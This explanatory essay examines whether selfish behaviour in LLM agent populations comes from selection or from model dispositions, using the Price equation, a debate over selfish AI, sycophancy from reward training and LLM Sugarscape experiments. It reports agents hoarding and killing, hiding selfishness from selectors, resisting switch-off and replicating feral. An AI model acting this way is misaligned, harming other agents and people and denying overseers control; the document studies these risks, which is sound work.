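# How to tell whether selfishness in AI agent populations comes from selection or from dispositions

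## What selection and dispositions each claim about selfish agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model (LLM), that takes actions over many steps to pursue a task. Researchers often run many agents together in one environment. In some of these populations, agents that do well copy themselves and agents that do badly disappear, which makes evolution by natural selection possible. Agents in such populations sometimes hoard, defect or attack. The two main explanations are that selection among the agents made the population selfish, or that the underlying model behaved selfishly from the start.

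In a hypothetical population, a hundred agents draw food from a common stock that can sustain ten units per agent per round. An agent that saves enough food makes a copy of itself, and an LLM slightly rewrites the parent's instructions for the offspring. An agent that runs out of food is removed. At round 50, the average agent takes 14 units. Perhaps agents with greedier instructions saved more food and copied themselves more often, so their descendants filled the population. Or perhaps the language model behind all hundred agents tends to take about 14 units from a common stock, and did so in round 1 as well.

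The round-50 figure is consistent with both selection and dispositions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of LLM agents fail to preserve the renewable resource they manage in the GovSim evaluation. Overuse is common enough that finding it in an evolving population is weak evidence that evolution caused it.

### Selfishness as a score, and the conditions for selection

Selfishness here means behaviour that raises an agent's own payoff while harming others, and a claim about it must state how it is measured, such as by share taken, amount withheld or attack rate. These measures do not include intentions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also leaves intentions out, counting a lion that kills a rival's cubs as selfish whatever its intentions. But Hendrycks defines selfishness as, roughly, behaviour that spreads an agent's own information,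 often while harming others. Under that definition, an AI that helps other AIs but not humans can count as selfish, and the claim that selection favours selfishness is nearly true by definition.

Scoring agents by payoff instead does not show whether those that take the most also leave the most descendants. As Hendrycks also points out, an agent that hoards everything for itself can leave fewer descendants than one that spends resources on offspring.

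A population is a set of agents whose members or their copies make up the next generation. A trait is any feature a researcher can score for each agent, such as units taken per round. Reproductive success, or fitness, is the number of descendants an agent leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it survives. A lineage is a chain of agents, prompts or models in which each is an exact or altered copy of the one before.

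The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote them in full in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). In the food example, the agents' instructions must differ, the differences must affect how many copies an agent makes, and an offspring must resemble its parent more than it resembles other agents.

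If any condition fails, there is no selection on the trait, even if competition looks fierce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gives the example of models that copy their own weight files. Because the copies are exact, the models replicate but cannot evolve. Hintze also built very small language models that reproduce less exactly. Each one writes out a program, its "genome", which then trains the next model, and errors in the writing are the mutations. In the simplest version, every mutation broke the program. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which never run, and in one mutant the word "ever" turned into "evs." All 20 of that mutant's children carried the error, so the variation was heritable, but a misspelt comment doesn't help a model reproduce.

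Lewontin's conditions are also very easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich stress that they do not specify where the variation comes from or who decides which variants reproduce. Both a wolf pack and a dog breeder's kennel satisfy them.

### Five explanations for the same 14 units

Selection is a change in a population's average trait because agents with different trait values leave different numbers of descendants. If selection produced the 14 units, then greedier agents left more descendants than their more modest contemporaries, and the rise should vanish when the experimenter picks parents at random. (The Price equation turns the first half of that prediction into a number.)

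A disposition is a behavioural tendency that an agent has from its model's training or its instructions, before any reproduction in the population. If selfishness comes from a fixed disposition, the agents of round 1 should already have taken about 14 units. They should also score the same as their round-50 descendants on a common test, in which every agent faces the same choice in the same situation. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), a study of LLM agents in a survival simulation, attributes everything it observed, including cooperation, aggression and hoarding, to the interaction between the model's pretrained policy and the prompt. It calls that policy a kind of genetic memory.

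In the same study, attacks disappeared entirely when the researchers replaced the struggle to survive with competition for mates, in which every agent lives but not every agent reproduces. So a model can have a fixed tendency to attack that appears only when its survival is at stake. A third explanation, then, is that agents are responding to present circumstances. They take 14 units because the stock is low, or because their neighbours have started grabbing. If so, a round-50 agent put back into round-1 conditions will take what agents took in round 1. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites findings that LLM agents change their behaviour from round to round, respond to incentives, and shift with the wording of a game even when its strategic structure stays the same. This explanation is probably the easiest to mistake for selection, because a shrinking stock can produce a smooth rise in the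 amount taken without any heredity.

Mutation bias is a tendency of the copying step to push a trait in one direction, regardless of which agents reproduce. It is a serious possibility whenever a language model rewrites the parent's prompt, because the model has its own tendencies and might make each version a little bolder than the last. With one generation per round, a rewrite that adds about 0.08 units each time moves the population from ten units to 14 by round 50, without any agent outcompeting another. If mutation bias is the cause, offspring take more than their own parents on average, even when the parents take little, and the rise continues in a neutral run, where copying and variation go on but parents are chosen at random.

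In a 2024 study, Vallinder and Hughes had LLM agents play a donation game in which the top half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers on strategy. They acknowledged that their design could not rule out a mutation bias between generations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to address this problem.

That leaves drift, a change in the average trait caused by chance differences in who reproduces. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) works out the mathematics for words in a body of text that models keep rewriting. A neutral variant's expected frequency in the next generation equals its current frequency, so there is no trend. But random fluctuations accumulate until the variant has vanished or taken over, and a variant that starts in *k* of *M* places takes over with probability *k*/*M*. If agents reproduce by the same kind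 of random draw, one greedy set of instructions among a hundred will eventually take over in about one run in a hundred, and one among ten in about one run in ten. Many LLM simulations are small. If drift is the cause, repeated runs should change in different directions and average out to no change, which a researcher with a single run cannot check.

### Where selection and disposition meet

Selection and dispositions can both explain selfish behaviour in the same population. Suppose half the agents run on model A, which tends to take 10 units, and half on model B, which tends to take 15. The average is 12.5. If B's agents leave three descendants for every two that A's agents leave, B makes up 60 per cent of the next generation and the average rises to 13, although no individual agent has become greedier. Training explains where B's tendency came from and selection explains why it spread,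 so asking only whether the behaviour comes from one or the other will give a muddled answer.

Training can itself work like selection. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat a model's possible outputs as the population. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, and any trait that tends to occur in those outputs becomes more common too, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from "another person" in the prompt and a reward that depended only on the right answer. When the training hints were correct at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following a hint that is right half the time gives more correct answers than guessing among four options, so deference to hints rose along with the reward.

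A tendency that arises this way still counts as a disposition when the model enters a population of agents, because no agent there has reproduced yet. But the model did not learn it only from human text.

### The dispute over selfish AI

People draw very different conclusions about risk depending on whether they attribute selfishness to selection or to dispositions. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development because companies and states compete. He expects that there will be many agents, that each new version will build on earlier ones, and that some versions will spread further than others.

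The step from there to selfishness depends on which traits help an agent spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It will tend to get better results for its owner, so more owners will adopt it. An agent that is awkward to switch off will stay on longer. Hendrycks gives several answers to the objection that humans will just choose the well-behaved agents. Agents without selfish traits may be less competitive, so other developers will build the selfish kind anyway. An agent that understands its situation may behave well while people are choosing which agents to keep. And people may already depend on an agent by the time they want to select against it.

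Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Many dog breeds went through variation, heredity and differential reproduction and became meek, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. On this view, whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction, and so far humans control it for AI. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Commercial competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished crashes. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

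They argue that a well-behaved impostor, an agent that hides its selfishness from its selectors, must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations while designers failed to select against it. They do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous in one case, if the systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power.

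Boudry and Friederich have the stronger logical argument, because Lewontin's conditions do not determine the direction of change. Their airline comparison is weaker, because a crash is public, whereas an agent that quietly cuts corners may please its owner for years. They also concede that AI is more opaque than earlier technologies and has a much wider range of uses. The underlying disagreement between the two papers is about whether more selfish agents get copied more, and neither paper measures this.

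Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction under different names in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They say that even very simple ecosystems of self-copying programs reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception.

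They are less comfortable than Boudry and Friederich about the breeder scenario, though. Farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, increases the ability of AI systems to deceive people and escape control. Any imperfect control over copying also selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistance. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have grown stronger for decades and are no harder to control. That is true, but chess programs are a weak test because they can only move pieces. Boudry replies more convincingly to the point that thousands of users now copy and modify open models, arguing that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders and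 that dogs and medieval crops came about that way.

The exchange reached *PNAS* in July 2026 and turned to deception in current models. Boudry holds that the apparent deception comes from training data. Models learn from text by people who lie, and they continue a story about a rogue AI the way such stories go. A deceptive moth's genes gain from the deception, but Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. If there is any effect on fitness, it is probably negative, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. A Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass deceptiveness to their offspring.

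In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that deception, "whether evolved or emerging from training", gives a system leverage over humans. The system might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation, which could start an ecosystem scenario. They add that breeders can judge complex systems only by outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for.

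Boudry's claim is about where deception comes from and the reply is about what it can lead to, so they only partly conflict and both could be right. Boudry's account of the origin does look too narrow given the hint experiment, in which reward increased a tendency nobody had asked for. But selection in that experiment acted on outputs during training, and no agent gained descendants by deferring to a hint, so the experiment does not provide the Darwinian case that Boudry finds missing.

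Attribution matters because the remedies differ. If selection made the hundred agents greedy, the remedy is to change which agents get copied. Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication and changes to selection pressures, and Boudry, despite disagreeing with them, supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If the greed is a disposition of the model, choosing which agents reproduce by lottery would leave every agent taking 14 units, and someone has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. If both causes are present, retraining alone may not last, because the next greedy variant to appear will spread under the old rules. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The choice between these remedies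 needs measurable thresholds for the same reason.

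## Measuring selection with the Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is positive when agents with higher trait values, such as greedier agents, leave more descendants. The transmission term is positive when offspring have higher trait values than their parents. Both terms have the units of the trait, so if the average agent takes four more units of food than its ancestors did, a researcher can calculate how many of those units come from selection and how many from transmission.

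### Deriving the two terms

In a generation of *N* agents, each agent *i* has a trait value *z*, such as the share it keeps of a pot that it splits with a partner. Its relative reproductive success, *w*, is the number of descendants it leaves in the next generation divided by the average number across all *N* agents. An agent with *w* = 2 leaves twice as many descendants as average, and the average of *w* over the generation is always 1.

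Write *z*′ for the average trait among agent *i*'s descendants, and Δ*z* = *z*′ − *z* for the difference between them and their parent. E( ) means the average over all *N* parents. A parent with many descendants counts for more in the next generation, in proportion to its *w*, so the next generation's average trait is E(*wz*′). The rest is rearrangement, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out in much the same way:

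1. By definition, the change in mean *z* = E(*wz*′) − E(*z*).
2. Since *z*′ = *z* + Δ*z*, this equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*) − E(*z*).
3. Since E(*w*) = 1, multiplying E(*z*) by E(*w*) changes nothing, which gives [E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*)] + E(*w*Δ*z*).
4. The bracket is the definition of a covariance, so the change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term and E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term. An agent that leaves no descendants has no *z*′, but its *w* is zero, so it adds nothing to the transmission term, though it still counts in the covariance.

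The covariance divides by *N*. Most statistical software divides by *N* − 1 by default, which makes the selection term too large in a small population, so the two terms no longer add up to the total.

### The same rise from two causes

Four agents keep shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.5. In population A they leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring, and each offspring keeps 0.05 less than its parent. In population B every agent leaves one offspring, which keeps 0.10 more than its parent.

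| Parent's share | Offspring in A | Share of each offspring in A | Offspring in B | Share of each offspring in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | none | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Average: 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

The average number of offspring is 1 in both populations, so *w* is just the number of offspring. In A, E(*wz*) = (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.6)/4 = 0.65. Subtracting the parents' average of 0.50 gives a selection term of +0.15. Every offspring keeps 0.05 less than its parent, so the transmission term is −0.05 and the total is +0.10. In B everyone has the same *w*, so the selection term is zero and the total equals the transmission term, +0.10.

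The averages alone don't distinguish the two populations, since both rise from 0.50 to 0.60. But if the experimenter picked parents by lottery and left the copying step alone, the average should fall by 0.05 per generation in population A and keep rising by 0.10 in population B.

### What a researcher has to record

The calculation needs every agent's trait, the number of descendants each one left, and who descends from whom.

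"Every agent" includes agents that died without offspring, which are the easiest to leave out of a log. Suppose the log of population A omits the agent that kept 0.2. The remaining parents average 0.60, the same as the offspring, so the population seems unchanged. The selection term falls from +0.15 to +0.05 and cancels the transmission term.

Accurate parentage records matter because the Price equation holds even when the records are wrong. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that descendants can be assigned to ancestors entirely arbitrarily. If a log lists the wrong parents for some offspring, the two terms will still have the right sum, but both may be wrong.

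An offspring can also have several parents, like the newcomers whom survivors advised in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game. It then counts as a fraction of an offspring for each parent. Agents with no parent in the population, such as those the experimenter added, require a third term in the equation. If these agents make up a quarter of the next generation and average 0.9, while the descendants of the old agents still average 0.5, the mean rises to 0.6 with no net change from selection and transmission.

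Frank stresses that the transmission term contains everything the selection term leaves out, including lightning strikes and new sources of food as well as copying errors. A surviving agent counts as its own descendant, so if it takes more this round because the stock is low, its Δ*z* is positive and the transmission term rises, although nobody rewrote its instructions. To separate such reactions from mutation bias, a researcher can score parents and offspring on a common test instead of in the changing environment.

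Even then, mutation bias can be measured in more than one way. The standard transmission term weights each parent by its reproductive success. Frank also gives a version, Cov(*w*, *z*′) + E(Δ*z*), whose second term is a plain average over all parents. The two versions can give different results. Suppose that in population A the 0.2 agent, which left no copies, would have produced a copy that kept 0.4, and that all the other copies match their parents exactly. The standard version counts the whole 0.15 rise in the mean as selection, because it gives no weight to an agent that left no copies. Frank's other version counts 0.10 as selection and 0.05 as mutation bias.

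When an animal dies without reproducing, biologists can rarely find out what its offspring would have been like. This is easy with LLM agents, because the rewriting model can produce a copy of any agent's instructions, including those of agents that died. The unweighted average is therefore a good direct measure of what the rewriting model does to a trait. The rest of this account uses the standard selection and transmission terms.

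### Adding up generations

The change over many generations is the sum of the changes in each, so the terms can be added across generations. If the average agent goes from 10 units of food to 14 in 50 generations, the 50 selection terms and the 50 transmission terms must sum to 4. The selection terms might total +3 and the transmission terms +1, or they might total +6 and −2.

The total can also be zero while both terms are large. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes a familiar example from biology, in which mutation adds harmful gene variants as fast as selection removes them. Greed in a population of agents could likewise hold steady at a moderate level if selection added 0.05 each generation and a rewriting model that tends to soften instructions removed 0.05. If the developer then switched to a model that copied instructions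 more faithfully, greed would start to rise.

Researchers have to apply the equation to each generation separately and then add up the terms. The equation also holds for a direct comparison of the founders with their last descendants, but it divides the change differently. Suppose four identical founders keep 0.5 and leave one copy each, and copying errors make the copies keep 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These copies then reproduce as in population A. Calculated one generation at a time, selection contributes +0.15 and transmission −0.05. If the researcher skips the middle generation, the selection term is zero because the founders don't differ from one another, and the transmission term is the whole +0.10, which makes population A look like population B.

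This is a danger when only the starting and final prompts were recorded, because selection among the variants that arose in between is then counted in the transmission term.

### How much covariance chance produces

*Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a 2021 workshop report, notes that chance alone will produce a nonzero selection term. Suppose a lottery decides which 6 of 12 agents survive. The trait doesn't affect who survives, but the survivors' average trait value will rarely be exactly the same as the average for all twelve.

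When a lottery picks *n* survivors from *N* agents, the standard error of the survivors' average is *s*√(1/*n* − 1/*N*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the trait among the *N* agents, this time with *N* − 1 in the denominator. For 6 survivors out of 12, this is *s*√(1/12), or about 0.29 standard deviations. If the agents' shares have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lottery typically moves the average up or down by about 0.06, which is more than half of the rise in populations A and B.

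These accidents add up over generations. If copying keeps restoring the variation, the summed selection term after ten such generations has a standard error of 0.29 × √10, or about 0.9 standard deviations. The error is much smaller in larger populations, falling to 0.03 for one generation with 600 survivors out of 1,200. Very unequal reproduction increases it. If one agent founds the whole next generation by chance, the standard error is about one standard deviation, regardless of the initial population size.

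A permutation test shows whether an observed selection term is larger than chance would usually make it:

1. Calculate Cov(*w*, *z*) from the log.
2. Leave the agents' traits as they are, and shuffle the numbers of descendants among the agents at random.
3. Calculate the covariance again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Count the fraction of shuffles in which the covariance is at least as large as the real one. This is the *p*-value.

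Population A is small enough to calculate the *p*-value by hand. There are 12 different ways to distribute 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring among four agents. Only one gives the largest possible covariance, +0.15, with the greediest agent getting two offspring and the least greedy getting none. The *p*-value is therefore 1/12, or 0.083, so even the clearest result possible with these numbers misses the usual 5 per cent threshold.

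With 6 survivors out of 12 agents, there are 924 possible sets of survivors. If the agents' traits are evenly spaced, the survivors' average must exceed the whole group's by about half a standard deviation for the *p*-value to fall below 5 per cent. For a run of many generations, the researcher can shuffle within each generation separately and add up the shuffled covariances to get an approximate range for the sum expected by chance.

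The test treats agents as independent, but in an evolving population they often aren't. Suppose the 12 agents belong to two families of six, one greedy and one modest, and only the greedy agents survive. Shuffling individual agents gives a *p*-value of 1/924. But if the greedy family also inherited better instructions for finding food, its six survivals may count as only one piece of evidence, and shuffling whole families gives a *p*-value of 1/2. Several independent runs are therefore better evidence than one run with many agents.

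Researchers can also remove chance through how they define fitness. Gardner notes that biologists often define it as the number of descendants an organism would be expected to leave, averaged over everything that might happen to it, and that this removes chance from the selection term. Nobody can rerun a generation in nature, but in a simulation a researcher can save the state of the population, replay the same generation a hundred times with different random numbers, and estimate each agent's fitness as its average number of descendants. With LLM agents this costs a hundred times as much, so it is probably worth doing only for a few important generations.

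### Why a covariance is not yet a cause

A selection term that remains after all of this still doesn't show that greed helped any agent reproduce, because steps 1 to 4 of the derivation assume nothing about causation. If greedy agents also happen to work faster, and have more descendants because of their speed, the covariance between greed and reproductive success is still positive. The simulated market has correlated traits like these. Similarly, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

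If the researcher has measured the other trait, *y*, they can use regression to fit *w* as a constant plus *az* plus *by*. The selection term then splits into *a*Var(*z*) + *b*Cov(*y*, *z*), as Frank shows. The first part reflects greed's association with reproductive success when speed is held fixed, and the second reflects the association between greed and speed. If *a* is zero, greed itself does nothing for reproduction and spreads only because greedy agents tend to be fast.

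But this works only for traits that someone thought to measure. To account for the others, the researcher has to intervene, for example by editing some agents' instructions to make them greedier and changing nothing else. Philosophers of biology have connected the Price equation with such interventions. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) credits Otsuka and Okasha with a causal interpretation of the equation, based on Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

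A selection term near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that greed brings little advantage or that the agents barely differ in greed. The covariance equals the slope of *w* on *z* multiplied by the variance of *z*. In population A the slope is 3 and the variance is 0.05, so the covariance is 0.15. If the four agents had kept shares half as far apart, with the same slope, the variance would be a quarter as large and the selection term would be less than 0.04, even though greed would be as advantageous as before. This matters for LLM agents because a hundred copies of one model with nearly identical instructions may have almost no variance in *z*, however much a greedier variant would gain if one appeared.

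Price himself seems to have run into this problem. In 1973 he was looking for statistical tests of whether the enzyme variation his laboratory had found in humans was neutral, a question close to the one here. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that his equation was of little help. He told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that it was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

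### The dispute over what the terms mean

Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, has persistently criticized how the equation is used. He accepts the algebra, but argues in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the equation is so general that its terms become meaningless unless the researcher also assumes something about how the trait affects fitness. He and his colleagues had earlier compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help the team.

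Gardner replies that the usefulness of such an answer depends on who is asking. A child learning football needs to be told that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. On this view, the Price equation is meant to define selection in every case, not to make predictions. A model of a particular population can't provide such a general definition.

Frank thinks he may have been the first to call the Price equation a mathematical tautology, and he meant it as a description, not an insult. Like the Price equation, analysis of variance rewrites a total as a sum of parts, and people judge it by whether the parts are useful. Frank argues that critics fault a general identity for lacking details that only a model of a particular case can supply.

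Defenders of the equation concede that it does not predict the future. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to songs that people learn from one another, grants that the right-hand side holds the same information as the left in a different format, and that the covariance may differ in the next generation.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes the criticism more precise. He shows that each statistical model of how a trait affects fitness has its own Price-like equation, provided the model includes at least a constant and a linear term. These equations are all identities that hold for any data, so the fact that one holds is no reason to believe the model behind it.

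His demonstration uses artificial data on 27,500 parents with trait scores from 0 to 1. He gave each parent a random number of offspring, with an expected value of 1 plus the square of its score, so the true linear effect was zero. The Price equation with a straight-line model balanced perfectly and gave a slope of 0.984. It also balanced with a squared term added, and the estimates were then 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared one, close to the true values of 0 and 1.

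The straight-line slope also depends on which parents are in the population. If their scores had been spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the same rule would have given a slope of about 0.5. Van Veelen treats a coefficient that changes with the population as a sign of the wrong model.

This problem is especially likely with selfishness, because what an agent gains from greed usually depends on the agents around it. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and a greedy agent leaves 0.6 more offspring than a generous one when its partner is generous, but 0.4 fewer when its partner is greedy. While greed is rare, the selection term is positive and greed spreads. The term falls to zero when 60 per cent of the agents are greedy, and is negative above that. A researcher who measured the slope in round 5 and projected it forward would expect greedy agents to take over, whereas including an interaction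 between an agent's own greed and its partner's in the model would lead to a prediction of a mixture.

The journal *eLife* published van Veelen's exchange with his reviewers. One reviewer suggested that the statistics in the Price equation simply describe the data at hand, and that the usual rules of statistical inference apply only when someone wants to predict or explain. The reviewer cited three defenders, Gardner, West and Wild, who had written that it is a mistake to think the theorist is doing a statistical analysis. They preferred to cast Mother Nature as the statistician. Van Veelen answered that Mother Nature has no cognition and can't analyse anything. He added that anyone who applies the equation to data without considering sample size or significance is not doing a serious empirical study.

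Much of this disagreement goes away for a log of AI agents. Van Veelen mainly objects to the regression coefficients and how people interpret them. The covariance is the same whichever of his models the researcher picks, so the defenders are right that it correctly measures how much of one generation's change came from unequal reproduction. But a researcher who asks why a population became selfish wants an explanation and has data from a limited number of agents, so van Veelen's demands apply in full. The permutation test meets one of them, and checking a model of how greed affects reproduction against the data meets another.

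### Selection terms measured during training

In the hint experiment on multiple-choice arithmetic, Soubki and colleagues estimated the terms while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model that is tiny by current standards. In five conditions, the training prompts included hints that were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. A sixth condition had no hints. All conditions used the same arithmetic problems, and each had three runs. A run consisted of 100 updates, each based on 16 new questions with eight answers per question.

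The trait was sycophancy, which the team measured on 512 fixed questions. For each question, they chose a wrong option, say B. They compared how often the model answered B when the hint was B with how often it answered B when the hint was a different wrong option. The difference is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them. A model that tends to answer B regardless of the hint also scores 0, because it picks B equally often in both cases.

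Each output has a probability instead of a number of descendants. The researchers sampled answers from the model just before an update, then divided each answer's probability under the updated model by its probability before the update. This ratio serves as *w*, and its average is 1. Whether an answer matches the hint doesn't depend on which version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero and any change must come from the covariance. For each update, they calculated one covariance for each of the two hints and took the difference, then summed the differences over the 100 updates.

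They also measured sycophancy directly every five updates, using separate samples. By the end of training, the summed estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Deference to wrong hints appeared only in conditions where the training hints had been right at least half the time. The influence of hints ended near zero where training hints had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or where there had been none.

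The Price equation is an identity, so the two figures had to agree apart from sampling error, and their close agreement shows only that the sampling method works. The evidence that reward caused the sycophancy is that the team got a different result when it changed how reliable the hints were and kept the problems the same.

A toy model in the same paper shows why the covariance could not have settled this. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which determines its chance of reward, and a trait that has no effect on reward but is more common among good answers or among bad ones, depending on the setting. Training made the trait more common in the first setting and rarer in the second, and the Price equation tracked both changes. The selection term is positive in the first setting, just as it is in the hint experiment, where following a reliable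 hint did earn reward.

Soubki and colleagues also found a case in which the two terms had opposite signs. They trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on arithmetic word problems and tracked its features, which are patterns of internal activity identified by a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The same text can activate a feature more or less strongly after an update, so the transmission term can be nonzero here. Over the first three updates, one feature's average activity fell by about 0.05 in all three runs. The selection term was about +0.10 and the transmission term about −0.15, so training was selecting for the feature, although someone who saw only the fall would have guessed the opposite.

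In all of these experiments, the population is one model's outputs rather than a set of agents, so whatever training selects appears in the agents as a disposition. Anyone who makes a claim about selection therefore has to name the population and the period. Suppose a hundred agents run on one trained model and all take 14 units in round 1. The agents don't differ, so the selection term for them is zero, and their greed is a disposition. But if the untrained model would have taken 10 units, the covariances summed over its training updates might account for all four extra units. If they do, the extra greed is both a disposition of the agents and a result of selection among the model's outputs during training. When training has selected a trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for that trait from the training reward.

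The two kinds of selection are harder to separate when agents keep training while they reproduce. An offspring whose model has had another round of reinforcement learning may be greedier than its parent because training selected greedier outputs. The agents' Price equation counts that difference in the transmission term, where it looks the same as a mutation bias. Frank shows that the transmission term can itself be split into selection and transmission terms at a lower level. To do this for agents, a researcher would need the family tree and the saved versions of the model from before and after each update.

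## Selfish behaviour in simulations where nothing is inherited

Selection among agents can make a population steadily more selfish only if offspring resemble their own parents. In some simulations of LLM agents, offspring inherit nothing, and in others agents don't reproduce. Agents in these simulations still kill each other and exhaust shared resources, so something other than selection among them must cause this behaviour.

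### Attacks among founders

In Sugarscape, a computer model that Epstein and Axtell described in 1996, simple creatures gather sugar on a grid. Researchers rebuilt it in 2025, replacing the creatures with LLM agents and the sugar with energy. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put or send a message. It gains 50 when it reaches an energy source. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and can reproduce if it has 150 units and fewer than 60 agents are alive. Agents can also give energy to others they can see, or kill them and take their energy.

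Every agent receives the same system prompt, which lists these rules but sets no goal. A second prompt, updated at each step, describes the agent's surroundings, energy, age, messages and memory notes from earlier steps. It also names the agent's parent and descendants. Neither prompt describes a way for offspring to inherit a parent's strategy or personality, and the agents have no individual instructions to pass on. A parent can send messages to nearby offspring, just as it can to any other neighbour.

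Lewontin's heredity condition therefore fails, even if some agents reproduce far more than others. Suppose ten such agents each have a 50 per cent chance of attacking. Five happen to attack and leave two offspring each, and the other five leave none. The selection term is +0.5, because every parent attacked. But the offspring have the same model and prompt as everyone else, so half of them attack. The transmission term is −0.5, and the attack rate stays at 50 per cent.

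The most direct evidence about selfishness comes from trials with two agents and very little food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of these trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent. Both agents in each trial were present from the start, so selection in earlier generations could not have made them aggressive.

One attacker told its victim, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." The victim had already attacked it, and no food was in sight. So even among founders, some of the aggression was a response to circumstances.

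The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which fits six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six, but in only one out of six when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.08 for this difference, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for five attacks in six trials runs from about 36 per cent to nearly 100. So the study only roughly measures how often each model attacks. But even one unprovoked attack by a founder is enough to show that agents can attack without generations of selection behind them.

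### Does pretraining explain the attacks?

The researchers conclude that models acquire survival heuristics during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict huge amounts of mostly human text. People write about food, danger and rivals in ways that reflect their evolutionary history, and models, they argue, pick up the reasoning in that writing. This is plausible, since many of the agents tried to survive without being instructed to.

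But the study didn't experimentally vary the models' training. All eight models learned from human text, yet in the same situation one mostly attacked and another mostly shared. Learning from human text can't explain that difference. The models differ in size, data and fine-tuning all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

The effect of the game sentence is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its default aggression reflects a survival instinct rather than strategic play. But GPT-4o may equally be continuing whatever scene the prompt sets up, and starving characters may fight more often in survival stories than players do in friendly games. Unlike GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked only when the prompt mentioned a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate stayed at 50 per cent, so GPT-4o was the more aggressive of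 the two by default but the less aggressive in the game. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference to the behaviour.

Another experiment in the study casts doubt on the idea of a single survival heuristic. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. If one heuristic drove everything, the models that killed to stay alive should also have refused to cross. GPT-4o fits, since it completed the task in only a third of trials. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the scarcity trials, crossed the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually shared its energy, refused in two thirds of trials. (Refusing to cross harms no other agent, so it isn't selfish in the sense used here.)

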